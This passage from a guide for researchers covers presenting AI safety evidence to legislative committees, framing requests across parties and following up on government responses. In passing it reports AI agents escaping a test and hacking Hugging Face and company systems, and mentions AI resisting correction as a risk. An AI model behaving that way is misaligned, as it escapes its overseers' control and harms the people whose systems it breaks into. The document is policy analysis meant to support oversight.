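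Committee staff often tell witnesses which topics are likely to come up. In Australia, a 1988 Senate resolution gives witnesses the right to reasonable notice and a statement of the matters the committee expects to cover.

Committee members can use written evidence to question witnesses. At the Lords hearing in 2023, Lord Kamall quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's written claim that the government had set itself a harder task than other legislators had, and asked Birtwistle which legislators the Institute meant. Birtwistle answered that the comparison was mainly with the European Union, which was fair but much narrower than the written claim. Witnesses should reread their own evidence for claims that are broader than they mean.

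A witness can also correct the question. Lord Kamall asked whether regulators for each industry would handle AI better than a single regulator would. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute replied that some existing regulators, such as the competition and data protection authorities, already work across industries, so the choice was between existing bodies and a new one. Lord Kamall called this "a fair point", and the brief correction changed what the rest of the panel was discussing.

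Birtwistle said the institute thought somebody needed powers over the developers of large models, but had "not come to any firm conclusions" about which body should have them. Admitting this is better than inventing a view under pressure. But if a witness is asking for a particular institution, this is the question to prepare for most carefully.

Concrete examples also help, because a committee member could repeat them to a minister without notes. To explain why old rules fail with new technology, Birtwistle pointed out that Britain licenses human drivers, a system that stops making sense once the car drives itself.

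After a British hearing, witnesses receive the transcript and can correct errors, but they cannot rewrite an answer they regret. If a member asked for a figure they did not have, they can send it as further written evidence. An Australian witness can take a question "on notice", which means answering in writing by a date the committee sets. This is a sensible way to handle any uncertain figure, and it helps to reply early because staff may already be drafting. Witnesses can also use the reply to restate their request.

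### What persuades legislators and their staff

Caroline Kenny and colleagues surveyed and interviewed people who work in the British Parliament for a 2017 study published by the parliamentary office that briefs members on science. Their respondents used "research" loosely, to include statistics and charity reports as well as academic papers. They said they cared about whether the source was credible and whether the material was relevant to their current work, arrived in time and was in a form they could use. These self-reports may be somewhat flattering, since a member is unlikely to tell an interviewer that they choose studies that agree with their party.

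Experiments avoid that problem by recording what people do. In a study published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. They randomly assigned each legislator to receive a story about AI, expert information or a more general message, then recorded who followed the links or signed up for an event. Stories and expert information both attracted more interest than the general message, and neither was clearly better than the other.

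This suggests a researcher does not have to choose between data and a good example. But the Schiffs measured attention, and a legislator can open a fact sheet and reject everything in it. Emails from strangers also differ from evidence a committee has requested.

In 2021, Max Crowley and colleagues published a trial involving 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers who studied children and families. The organisers asked the offices chosen for the programme what they were working on, trained researchers to respond, and put the two in touch. Those offices later introduced about 23 per cent more bills that mentioned research than the other offices did, and their staff rated research as more useful for understanding issues.

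That is unusually good evidence for a field that mostly relies on interviews, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the chosen offices were already keener on science. But a bill can mention research and use it badly, and most bills in Congress never become law. British and Australian committee members also have far fewer staff than members of Congress, and ministers introduce most successful bills in those countries, so the method probably transfers there better than the reported figure does.

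Researchers should ask the committee's staff what they need. The clerk and the committee's specialists prepare the briefing papers and help to write the report, so spending half an hour explaining a test to them may have more effect than appearing as a witness a second time. A briefing for an individual member should fit on a page and include a question the member could put to the minister. "Which developers refused you access to a model this year?" is useful because the committee learns something from any answer, including a refusal to answer. Researchers should offer the same briefing to every party. Members of different parties already tend to rely on different research, and this is easier to correct early on than when the committee is voting on amendments.

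### Comments to American agencies

Researchers in the United States can also submit evidence formally to federal agencies. When an agency proposes a rule, it normally publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. Agencies also publish requests for information when they have no draft yet. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence that people cited in response to 40 such notices about AI from ten agencies.

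The researchers began with 13,698 comments and removed attachments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and some other material, which left 2,664. Most of the short comments they removed came from individuals. They used a language model to extract the citations and compared its output with passages people had marked by hand. The model found 81 to 90 per cent of the marked passages, depending on the form of the citation.

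For comments of equal length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature, at least through public comments. Companies may still have considerable influence, since the study measured what commenters cited but not how agencies used it. A company can also describe an unpublished test of its own model, which may matter more to an official than many citations.

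The cited research was split almost evenly between peer-reviewed articles and preprints, which researchers release before peer review. Researchers therefore don't need to wait for a journal to publish a finding before citing it, though a submission should say whether the finding has been peer reviewed. Every group often cited its own work, and a few organisations produced more than half of all the self-citations. Researchers also cite themselves in committee evidence. Four of the 29 footnotes in Kiden and colleagues' submission cite work by at least one of its authors. This is reasonable, since their expertise is the reason to listen to them, but a member who wants to rely on a claim will look for independent support.

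Tran and colleagues distinguish "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the options to the one they favour, from "honest brokers", who use it to widen the range of options. Someone asking for a new AI regulator is an issue advocate, but they can still describe the main alternatives fairly, as a broker would, and explain why they prefer the regulator. This also prepares the committee for the minister's reply.

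A comment to an agency and evidence to a committee have different jobs, so the same document rarely works for both:

| | Comment to a US agency | Evidence to a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Often the text of a draft rule | Broad questions about a problem |
| Duty of the recipient | Must consider comments before making a rule | May ignore any submission |
| What the recipient can do | Make a binding rule within existing law | Recommend action, including new law |
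| Most useful content | Data and changes to particular clauses | A clear request, with examples members can repeat |
| Chance to speak | Sometimes | By invitation |

Agencies have a duty to consider comments on proposed rules, but they often mention comments without changing a rule's binding text. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found no such change for about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments. According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect a rule in court. A committee report can also mention evidence that had no effect on its recommendations, so citations alone are a poor measure of influence on either agencies or committees.

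### Tracing a submission into a report

British committee reports usually cite written evidence by reference number and oral evidence by question number. Kiden and colleagues' submission is RAI0049, and the answers from Kiden's panel are at questions 17 to 27. Readers can search the report for those numbers to see what the committee used each citation to support.

The chapter in which a submission is cited indicates how the committee used it. The fourth chapter of the human rights committee's report covers problems with existing law, and the fifth sets out solutions, including the AI regulator. A footnote in the fourth chapter shows that a submission helped to describe the problem, but only a footnote in the fifth suggests that it helped with the remedy. The reader can then trace the cited paragraph to the list at the end, which Rijo counts as 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations, and see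 whether the point became something the government has to answer.

The next step is to compare what the researchers asked for with what the committee recommended.

| Kiden and colleagues | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Consider liability at every stage, from design to maintenance | Duties on everyone who designs, develops or deploys high-risk AI | Close |
| Accountability can shift between developers, owners and users | Duties should depend on each party's role | Close |
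| People have no mechanism to challenge decisions made with AI | Organisations should disclose and explain significant uses of AI | Partial |
| The government's plan missed the chance to propose an external advisory or oversight body | One regulator that can withdraw systems from the market | Partial |
| Separate legal frameworks for fields such as healthcare and aviation | A general AI act and a single regulator | Weak |

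Liability is the area the submission is most likely to have influenced. The researchers described a software update that causes harm across the country. The developer looks responsible, but an investigation may find that one user's settings caused the failure. A committee could use that example to explain why duties should depend on each party's role. The submission is much less likely to be the source of the proposal for a regulator. The researchers regretted the lack of an oversight body in a single sentence, without saying what powers it should have, and they preferred separate frameworks in some fields, which is a different approach.

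A submission may closely match the committee's recommendations without having influenced them. The call for evidence had already asked where liability should arise in developing, deploying and using AI, and the committee's specialist adviser was a law professor who works on AI. Privacy International had also called for accountability. A footnote would be better evidence of influence than similar wording, and a footnote that cites only RAI0049 would be better than one that lists it with five others. The best test is to consider what the committee would have recommended without the submission. If other witnesses had made the same point about liability, the committee would probably have recommended the same duties, and the submission would only have made them slightly easier to defend.

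## Winning agreement across parties

After the hearings, committee members have to agree on what to recommend. They settle the report in private, so researchers can't defend their proposal then. But researchers choose the wording of the original request, and that wording affects which members can support it.

### Why agreement matters

During drafting, any member can propose to weaken or delete a recommendation. How likely the change is to pass depends on how many seats each party holds. Labour, the governing party, holds seven of the 11 seats on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, so its members could pass a report on their own. On the Joint Committee on Human Rights, it holds six of 12 and would probably need support from other members.

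Agreement also matters when the report reaches a minister. In Monk's Australian model, the government was much more likely to accept at least part of a unanimous report than of a divided one. A minister who wants to reject a report can also use a dissenting member's arguments, and some senators on Australia's AI committee dissented.

Opposition support matters more after an election, when some opposition members may be ministers. A party that has endorsed a new body will find abolishing it more awkward. This matters most for bodies created by the executive, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

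### Whether the parties use the same research

Members of different parties may start from different evidence. The main study of this is *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, *Science*, 2025). It examined 49,345 reports and hearing documents from US congressional committees and 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning, which together contained 424,199 references to scientific papers.

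Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 196 more times over the next two-year Congress. The second result is stronger evidence because it compares each committee with itself. The gap was larger among think tanks, where documents from left-leaning ones were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

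The parties also cited different papers. Both parties cited 31.1 per cent of the papers that congressional committees had cited at least twice. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, Furnas and colleagues shuffled the citations at random, keeping the totals for each paper and each party the same. The shuffled data gave an overlap of 58.7 per cent. For think tanks, the observed overlap was 20.5 per cent and the expected overlap was 50.6 per cent.

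Different priorities explain some of this, since a party that cares about opioids will cite research on opioids. But the gap remained when the researchers compared documents with nearly identical titles. For example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank both wrote about the minimum wage. The first cited papers on who gains from an increase, while the second cited papers on lost jobs. They cited 62 papers in total, and one appeared in both documents.

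Trust in scientists may also play a part. In a survey of about 3,500 congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and others who work on policy, 96 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Complete trust was less common, at 44 per cent of the Democrats and 10 per cent of the Republicans.

None of this shows that Republicans ignore evidence. American scientists are mostly Democrats and may study questions that interest Democrats more. Committees can also cite research to justify decisions they have already made. However, a preliminary check found no sign that Republican committees made up the difference by relying more on witnesses from outside universities and research.

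Two of the researchers, Furnas and Wang, later studied the papers that both sides do cite. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (2026) found that these papers were older, less likely to be preprints, and cited much more often by other scientists. Think tank documents that cited them received 37 per cent more citations in later policy documents than similar ones that did not. For right-leaning think tanks the difference was 65 per cent. These are correlations, so citing one of these papers in a submission will not necessarily bring the submission more readers.

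AI risk research is at a disadvantage here because much of it is recent and appears first as preprints, and because computer science had only 20 to 25 per cent of the cross-party citations that chance would predict. However, the congressional data end with the Congress of 2019–20, before most current AI risk research existed, and there is no equivalent study of Britain or Australia. As an easy precaution, researchers can still support each important claim with more than one kind of source. A government test result, a company's own incident report and an established economics paper may reach members who would distrust a list of AI safety preprints.

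### What voters of each party respond to

American voters disagree much less about AI risk than about what government should do. In a July 2026 survey, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84 per cent of Republicans and 85 per cent of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. In a February and March survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities in both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, which appears to describe the same survey, puts those majorities at 53 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats.

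The wording of a poll can narrow that gap. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that they wanted the most powerful AI built only if people could shut it down and keep it under control, by margins that held across parties. Asked to choose between pairs of policies, voters as a whole preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful AI by 66 to 21. AIPI campaigns for AI safety, and "mandatory standards" is an attractive phrase that mentions no drawback. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, an April 2026 survey, did mention one. A majority still preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead in AI, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters were.

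Two message tests seem to conflict on whether to mention catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested themes on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them. Existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, did worst in every demographic group. But Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found that an argument for safety guardrails that included catastrophic risks worked with both conservatives and liberals. The argument began with current problems such as job losses and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face that summer, and only then discussed future catastrophes.

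The order may explain the difference, because a listener who already accepts that an AI agent broke out of a test can more easily accept the idea of losing control of a stronger one. The incident may also have changed people's minds, since it happened after the first test. The second test used focus groups, which are useful for finding an argument but too small to measure its effect on the public.

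Voters' opinions are only a rough guide to those of committee members, who spend months on the subject. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) used surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023 and found that Republicans were less supportive of regulating AI in general and of most of the specific measures in the surveys. An argument can therefore convince a Republican that AI is dangerous without persuading them to support a new regulator.

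### Three framings of the same risk

A framing is a choice of which reason for acting to emphasise. Recent British committee reports have used three: public trust as a condition of economic growth, national security, and the protection of rights. All three can apply to the same event, such as an AI agent escaping from a test and breaking into a company's computers.

| Framing | Why the escape matters | Body it most naturally supports | Cheapest way for a minister to agree |
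|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and growth | Businesses won't use agents they can't rely on | A testing institute that publishes results | A voluntary safety label |
| National security | A hostile state could use the same abilities, or the agent could enter government systems | A testing institute with access to secret information | More money for cyber defence |
| Rights | People whose data the agent took have no clear way to obtain redress | A regulator that hears complaints | New guidance for existing regulators |

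The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began with economic growth. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. That would require people throughout the economy to use AI, and the committee warned that "this will not happen if AI is not trusted". Ministers of both main parties have said much the same. In November 2023 Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that safety was "a necessary precondition to innovation". Labour's Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs that seizing the opportunity of AI "requires confidence in and understanding of the technology itself". Because ministers from both parties have used this argument, it is a good one to offer a cross-party committee.

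The argument that safety supports growth is also easy to use against safety, because a minister can reject any measure that seems to threaten growth. Reynolds did this in December 2026 when he argued that a frontier AI law might leave Britain without access to the best models. Trust can also rise without any improvement in safety, for example through good advertising. Camrose addressed this by saying AI had to be "worthy of people's trust", a phrase researchers could usefully borrow.

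In August 2023, the House of Commons science committee listed 12 challenges for AI governance. The last was the possibility that AI threatens human life. According to Boston Global Forum's *Commons committee sets 12 challenges for AI governance*, the committee concluded that if it does, "governance needs to provide protections for national security". Members who dislike regulation can often support this, because nearly everyone sees protecting the country as the government's job. Security agencies also have knowledge that companies lack.

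Gallup found that Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats about AI's effect on American national security, so some may hear the word "security" as a reason to build AI faster. The security framing may therefore work less well on the political right than people sometimes assume. Security work also tends to be secret, which makes it harder for a committee to check later whether the institute is doing what the committee asked for.

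The Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that "the government must act to protect these fundamental rights", meaning equality, privacy and an effective remedy. This rights framing is better than the other two at showing a committee identifiable victims and giving it a reason to ask for legal powers, but it may divide parties more. Among the local US officials, the gap between Republicans and others was somewhat larger for audits of bias in hiring (a regression coefficient of −0.39) and rules on sentencing and parole (−0.40) than for a general requirement that AI be safe, robust and fair (−0.31). The differences between these coefficients are small and could be due to chance.

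The human rights committee proposed a regulator even though its members came from several parties, but it exists to protect rights, so it was unusually receptive to arguments about them. Its members also appealed to growth, saying that none of their proposals "need compromise" the use of AI for growth where it is safe. For a British committee on business or science, it is probably best to begin with trust, use security to justify testing frontier models, and use rights where the proposal involves redress.

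### How the British and American institutes changed their names

Britain's institute has changed its name several times. It began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, then became the Frontier AI Taskforce and, that November, the AI Safety Institute. The chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee remarked on the "continual name changes" that month, when the body was about seven months old.

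In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would run a new team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers had chosen bias as one of the subjects for the institute's first tests in 2023, so the change narrowed its remit.

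Parliament had made a similar argument to ministers a year earlier. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee thought the government's view of AI safety was too narrow and wanted more attention to opportunities and to near-term security and societal risks. The renaming met the request on security but shifted attention away from some of the societal risks.

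The American change went further. The Biden administration had created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the commerce department. In June 2025, President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept its voluntary agreements with companies and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems, including any backdoors in them, and to help protect American companies from foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

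Both changes can reasonably be called successful adaptations. Each body survived under a government with different priorities from the one that created it, and kept specialists who would have been hard to replace. In *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* (Open Forum), Greg Sadler wrote that Britain had changed the name "without significantly changing its priorities", and suggested that "security" might have been the better word from the start. Sadler runs Good Ancestors, the charity that gave evidence to the Australian Senate, and was arguing for an Australian institute, so he had some reason to stress continuity. But later events partly support him. In July 2025 the British institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, meaning methods for making AI systems do what their developers intend. According to the transcript published by Byrne, the institute's November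 2026 letter to the prime minister discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without people.

The case against this approach is that survival is a low standard. People who supported the British institute because of its work on bias lost what they wanted, and the human rights committee later heard about many of the harms that the institute had stopped emphasising. In the United States, a body set up to make AI safer now also has the job of resisting some foreign safety rules. The new names may not have saved either institute. Before renaming the British one, Labour had promised to strengthen it, and might have kept it under any name. The new name is more likely to have saved the American one, because the Trump administration openly criticised its predecessor's approach to AI safety.

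The British change looks like a success, and the American one a partial success, to someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risks, but both were losses for someone who cares mainly about discrimination. A committee can reduce the ambiguity by recommending specific functions as well as a name, so that it can later ask which of those functions the institute still performs.

### What consensus cost the House AI task force

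In February 2024, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives, launched a task force on AI. It had 12 Republican and 12 Democratic members, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu led it. Neither party could outvote the other, which can produce deadlock, as it did on a congressional bioethics board in the 1980s.

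This task force did produce a report, on 17 December 2024. It was 253 pages long, with 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters (Iyer and Hendrix, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, 2024). The chapters covered subjects from national security and civil rights to farming, but none was devoted to the loss of human control over AI.

The report favored having existing agencies regulate AI in their own industries and did not recommend a new AI regulator. Congress would add rules gradually as problems became clear. The report said there was limited evidence for restricting open models, whose developers publish the weights. One of the most divisive questions was whether federal law should override state AI laws. The report noted that Congress had the power to do this and recommended a study of the existing rules.

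The task force had kept its members together by postponing the question of state AI laws, but this did not stop the House majority from trying to settle it alone five months after its report. Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted that the report came out as Republicans prepared to take full control of Congress and the White House. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, without a single Democratic vote, that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that part by 99 votes to 1.

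The compromise may still have been worth making. If Democrats had written their own report in December 2024 calling for a strong regulator, the new Congress would almost certainly have ignored it. Members of both parties also spent ten months learning the subject together. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill to write the renamed American testing center into law, a bigger step towards a lasting institution than anything the report said about regulators. It is hard to know whether the task force contributed to this, since Obernolte was interested in AI before he led it.

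Researchers who hoped for better technical standards or more public research lost little through consensus, but those who wanted licences for frontier models got nothing. Opponents could also cite a report with Democratic support as evidence that a new regulator was unnecessary.

### Whether a broad framing drops the risk

Some researchers object that broad framings win signatures by removing the danger that motivated the research. For example, the Commons science committee's twelfth challenge started with a threat to human life and ended with national security, a much smaller and more familiar problem. A government could respond by protecting power stations from hackers and do nothing about AI systems that resist correction. Officials would then hire cyber specialists and measure success in blocked attacks, and after a few years nobody there would remember the original worry.

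People can support the same institution for different reasons. In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called agreements of this kind "incompletely theorized" and argued that they allow societies to make decisions despite deep disagreement. A Conservative worried about foreign hackers and a Liberal Democrat worried about privacy can both vote for an institute that tests whether AI agents escape, without believing that AI could end civilisation.

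Recent British reports suggest that a broader argument can still include the original danger, loss of control. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began with growth and trust, but it also named loss of control among the risks and listed the lack of power to halt deployment as a gap. Its chair, Byrne, later asked Burnham directly about companies using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". However, the committee's report followed a summer of incidents that made loss of control easier to discuss, and the same framing might have hidden the risk in a year with fewer incidents.

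Sunstein's kind of agreement also leaves new institutions vulnerable, because supporters who never agreed on why a body should exist have no shared reason to object when a minister changes its work. Members who supported the British institute because they worried about biological weapons had little reason to defend its research on bias.

As a rough guide, at the British acceptance rates of 34 per cent for medium changes and 14 per cent for large ones, it makes sense for a researcher to replace a large request with a medium one if the smaller body would do more than about 41 per cent as much good as the larger one (14 divided by 34). A testing institute without enforcement powers might do that much good. For someone whose main concern is loss of control, an institute that studied only cyber-attacks would not, even if every member of the committee signed the report.

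Researchers therefore do better to compromise on the stated reasons for a new body than on its duties. For example, a recommendation might say that the institute exists "to support public trust in AI and protect national security", and then require it to "test whether frontier models can evade human control, and report the results to Parliament each year". Members can change the first part to suit their parties. If they delete the second, the proposal has lost its substance, and the researcher should consider whether the remaining text is worth supporting.

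Researchers should also tell members what worries them most, even when they lead with something else. Committees publish most of their evidence, so if a researcher talks only about growth to one party and only about extinction to another, someone will probably notice. It is safer to give everyone the same account, beginning with harms that have already happened and explaining why the weaknesses behind them could become much more dangerous in stronger systems.

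## Getting from a recommendation to a funded body

Once a committee has agreed on a recommendation, someone has to turn it into legal text, find the money and hire the staff. In Britain and Australia, ministers do this, and researchers can only press them to act. A committee of the US Congress can draft the legislation itself. Brazil's Senate asked a panel of lawyers to draft its AI bill.

### Reading a government response

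Ministers in Britain and Australia answer recommendations with a few stock phrases. "Note" is noncommittal. "Accept in principle" usually means that ministers like the aim but have not agreed to the method, the date or the cost, though it can be mistaken for full acceptance.

Suppose a committee asks for an AI regulator and receives this invented reply:

> The Government accepts this recommendation in principle. Effective oversight of AI is vital to public trust. Our expert regulators already work closely together, and we will set out further steps in due course.

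A real commitment names a body, a legal power, a sum of money or a date. This reply has none of them, though someone counting replies might score it as an acceptance. Nobody would disagree with its second sentence, and its third describes work that is already happening. The January 2025 promise to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing was better because it named a body and a legal change, but it had no date.

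A clear refusal can be more useful than a vague yes, because ministers usually give a reason that other people can test. Jonathan Reynolds rejected a frontier AI law on the grounds that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. The European Union already regulates the developers of such models, so a researcher could compare the dates on which new models reached customers in France and in Britain. If the gap is small, the committee can use that evidence to answer him at the next hearing. If it is large, his concern is reasonable and the researcher should probably ask for something narrower.

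Silence from the government is harder to interpret than any reply. Departments may disagree with each other, the minister may be new, or officials may just be busy. Most late British replies do arrive, so the sensible first step is to ask the committee's clerk whether the department has offered a new date.

### Tools for following up

A new body needs money even when it doesn't need a law. The British Treasury invites written representations from outsiders before a Budget. It also sets departments' budgets for several years at a time in spending reviews, and the next is due in 2027 under the timetable ministers adopted in 2024. The Treasury will rarely fund a body that the responsible department has left out of its bid, so it is better to send a proposal first to the official who writes that bid than to the chancellor. A body of 50 specialists that costs £7.5 million a year would take 1.5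 per cent of the £500 million in the latest Budget. It helps to present the cost as a percentage if the department has not yet divided the money.

Amending a bill that is already in Parliament avoids the wait for an AI bill. Any member of the House of Lords can propose an amendment, and the House will normally debate it if it falls within the bill's subject. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was in the Lords in October, when Narayan offered to consider proposals for it with parliamentarians and technical experts. A researcher could draft a clause on how operators should report near misses. A single regulator for all AI would fall outside the bill's subject, because most of its work would not concern cyber security.

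An amendment can be useful even if it never passes. A peer can propose one and withdraw it after the minister promises to do something similar. The promise is then in the official record, where a committee can quote it.

Members of both houses can also put written questions to ministers. Ministers can answer a broad question vaguely, as happened when an MP asked about the institute's statutory powers in July 2025, but it is harder to be vague about a number. An MP could ask how much of the £500 million will go to the institute in 2027–28, or how many developers have refused it access to a model since September. A researcher can draft such a question in ten minutes, and if the minister refuses to answer, the committee can ask about the refusal in person.

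Committees can call a minister back for a follow-up hearing, but they have many other subjects to cover. A researcher can make a follow-up easier by sending the clerk a page that lists each recommendation with the government's reply and anything the department has done since. This is much more useful than resending the original submission.

### The British reports of autumn 2026

The government missed its 14 November deadline for replying to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Business Quarter reported that the government replied on 20 November, stressing existing regulators, but Open Rights Group published a letter on 1 December complaining that there had been no reply.

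The dates probably explain the contradiction. The ten signatories, all campaigners or researchers, dated their letter 17 November, three days after the deadline and three days before the reported reply. They also wrote that the committee had published its report "two months ago", which fits mid-November better than December. They seem to have written the letter while the government was late and published it later without updating it. The government has therefore probably replied, six days late, without agreeing to a single AI regulator. This relies on one news article, so it would be safer to find the reply among the committee's own publications before quoting it.

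The letter also shows how hard it is to follow up a broad report. The signatories asked for an AI bill with five features, including duties throughout the AI lifecycle, bans on some uses and a well-resourced oversight body. A minister who has just declined to legislate can easily reject all five at once. One of them could work better as a separate request. According to Rijo, the committee wanted a bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain has signed but not ratified. Countries that join the convention must have an effective and independent way to oversee compliance. Ministers could meet this requirement by naming existing regulators, so ratification wouldn't guarantee a new body, but they would have to say which regulators and show that they had the necessary powers.

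The government's next reply is to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which published its report on AI safety on 18 November. It is due by 18 January 2027, the end of the usual two months. Officials will write most of it in December and early January, when a costing or a draft clause from researchers could still affect it. Researchers will find it harder to influence the government's position after the reply is published.

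The committee's report is the first of a series on the subject. Alongside it, the committee issued a new call for evidence on Britain's part in securing a global convention on AI safety in 2027. The call gives researchers a reason to write to the same members again while ministers are replying to the committee. The human rights committee has no comparable second stage, and its members will have to find time for one.

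### How scientists shaped the Atomic Energy Commission

In October 1945, less than three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US Senate set up a special committee on atomic energy. Unlike a British select committee, it could write a bill and send it to the full chamber. The scientists who had built the bomb had a good deal of influence on the committee's bill.

They began by opposing a bill drafted by War Department lawyers. Under the bill, nine part-time commissioners would oversee atomic energy, and an administrator, who could be a serving officer, would run it. People who broke the secrecy rules could go to prison for ten years. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on 3 October, and May's committee in the House of Representatives at first gave it a single day of hearings.

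Many of the scientists thought that the May-Johnson bill would keep research under military control and make ordinary scientific conversation a crime. Groups from the wartime laboratories sent physicists to Washington and combined into what is now the Federation of American Scientists. After their protests, May held a second day of hearings, where the physicist Leo Szilard testified against the bill. But Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, supported the bill at first, as did Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence.

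The opponents had a much better chance with the Senate's new committee. Its chair, Brien McMahon, was a first-term Democrat from Connecticut with no settled view on the subject. He appointed the physicist Edward Condon as scientific adviser and the lawyer James Newman as counsel. Condon helped teach the senators some nuclear physics, and Newman drafted a new bill with another government lawyer, Byron Miller. McMahon introduced it on 20 December. The bill put five full-time civilians in charge. President Truman, whose administration had first backed May-Johnson, endorsed civilian control early in 1946.

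In February, news broke that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic information. The following month, the committee adopted an amendment from Senator Arthur Vandenberg that gave a military board a say in a wide range of the commission's work. The scientists campaigned against it with allies in churches, unions and civic groups, and the committee received tens of thousands of letters. Vandenberg accepted a narrower version that let the board examine military uses of atomic energy and take its objections to the president, but not overrule the commissioners.

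Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. On 1 January 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime laboratories, factories and tens of thousands of contract workers from the army, so it did not have to argue for its first office, as most new bodies do.

The scientists had won civilian control and an advisory committee of their own, with Oppenheimer as its first chair, but they lost on secrecy. McMahon's first draft would have let basic research circulate freely, but the final act treated nearly all information about atomic weapons and their materials as secret until the commission released it. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Many of the scientists had also wanted international control of atomic weapons. An American law couldn't establish that, and talks at the United Nations soon stalled.

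Scientists inside the institution could still be overruled. In 1949 the advisory committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and Truman ordered work on it anyway. In 1954 the commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance. The commission had also acquired two conflicting jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Largely for that reason, Congress abolished it and split its work between two agencies, which took over in January 1975.

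This case is an imperfect model for AI researchers. In 1945 the government owned the technology, there was no nuclear industry to lobby against the bill, and physicists had enormous prestige because they had just helped to end a war. Today private companies own frontier AI and employ many of its leading researchers. The importance of staff probably does transfer. Szilard could only criticise a finished bill, while Condon and Newman worked for the committee before its bill was written. The nearest ordinary equivalent now is a fellowship that places a scientist in a congressional office for about a year.

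### Proposals for a new committee on AI

Some senators want to repeat the committee part of this history. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked for a select committee on AI from the start of the next Congress, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. His request followed news that a researcher had left Anthropic and warned of a race to build self-improving AI.

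In a letter released on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, made a similar proposal to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for Senate majority leader (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Four days later, Van Hollen proposed a bipartisan joint committee of both houses instead (Giella, 2026).

How far the new committee could take a recommendation depends on whether it could write bills. McMahon's committee could, and so could the joint committee that the 1946 act created to oversee the commission. Other special committees, including the Senate's committee on aging, can only investigate. Hickenlooper wrote that the AI committee could "complement the work of our other relevant committees", which sounds more like a committee that can only investigate. If so, it would have roughly the powers of a British select committee, and a researcher with draft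 clauses would do better to take them to the committees that already handle commerce and science.

Investigations can still help, because a committee with subpoena power can obtain safety records that outside researchers cannot. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the technology inquiries that members have promised for after 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses and gain that power.

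### The American bills of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet*, by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in the newsletter Transformer, compared three proposals for regulating frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. Each proposal would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Sponsors | How the regulator would work | Stage |
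|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Relies on independent organisations to verify safety; sets no binding federal standards | Revised text released; the July version went to two House committees |
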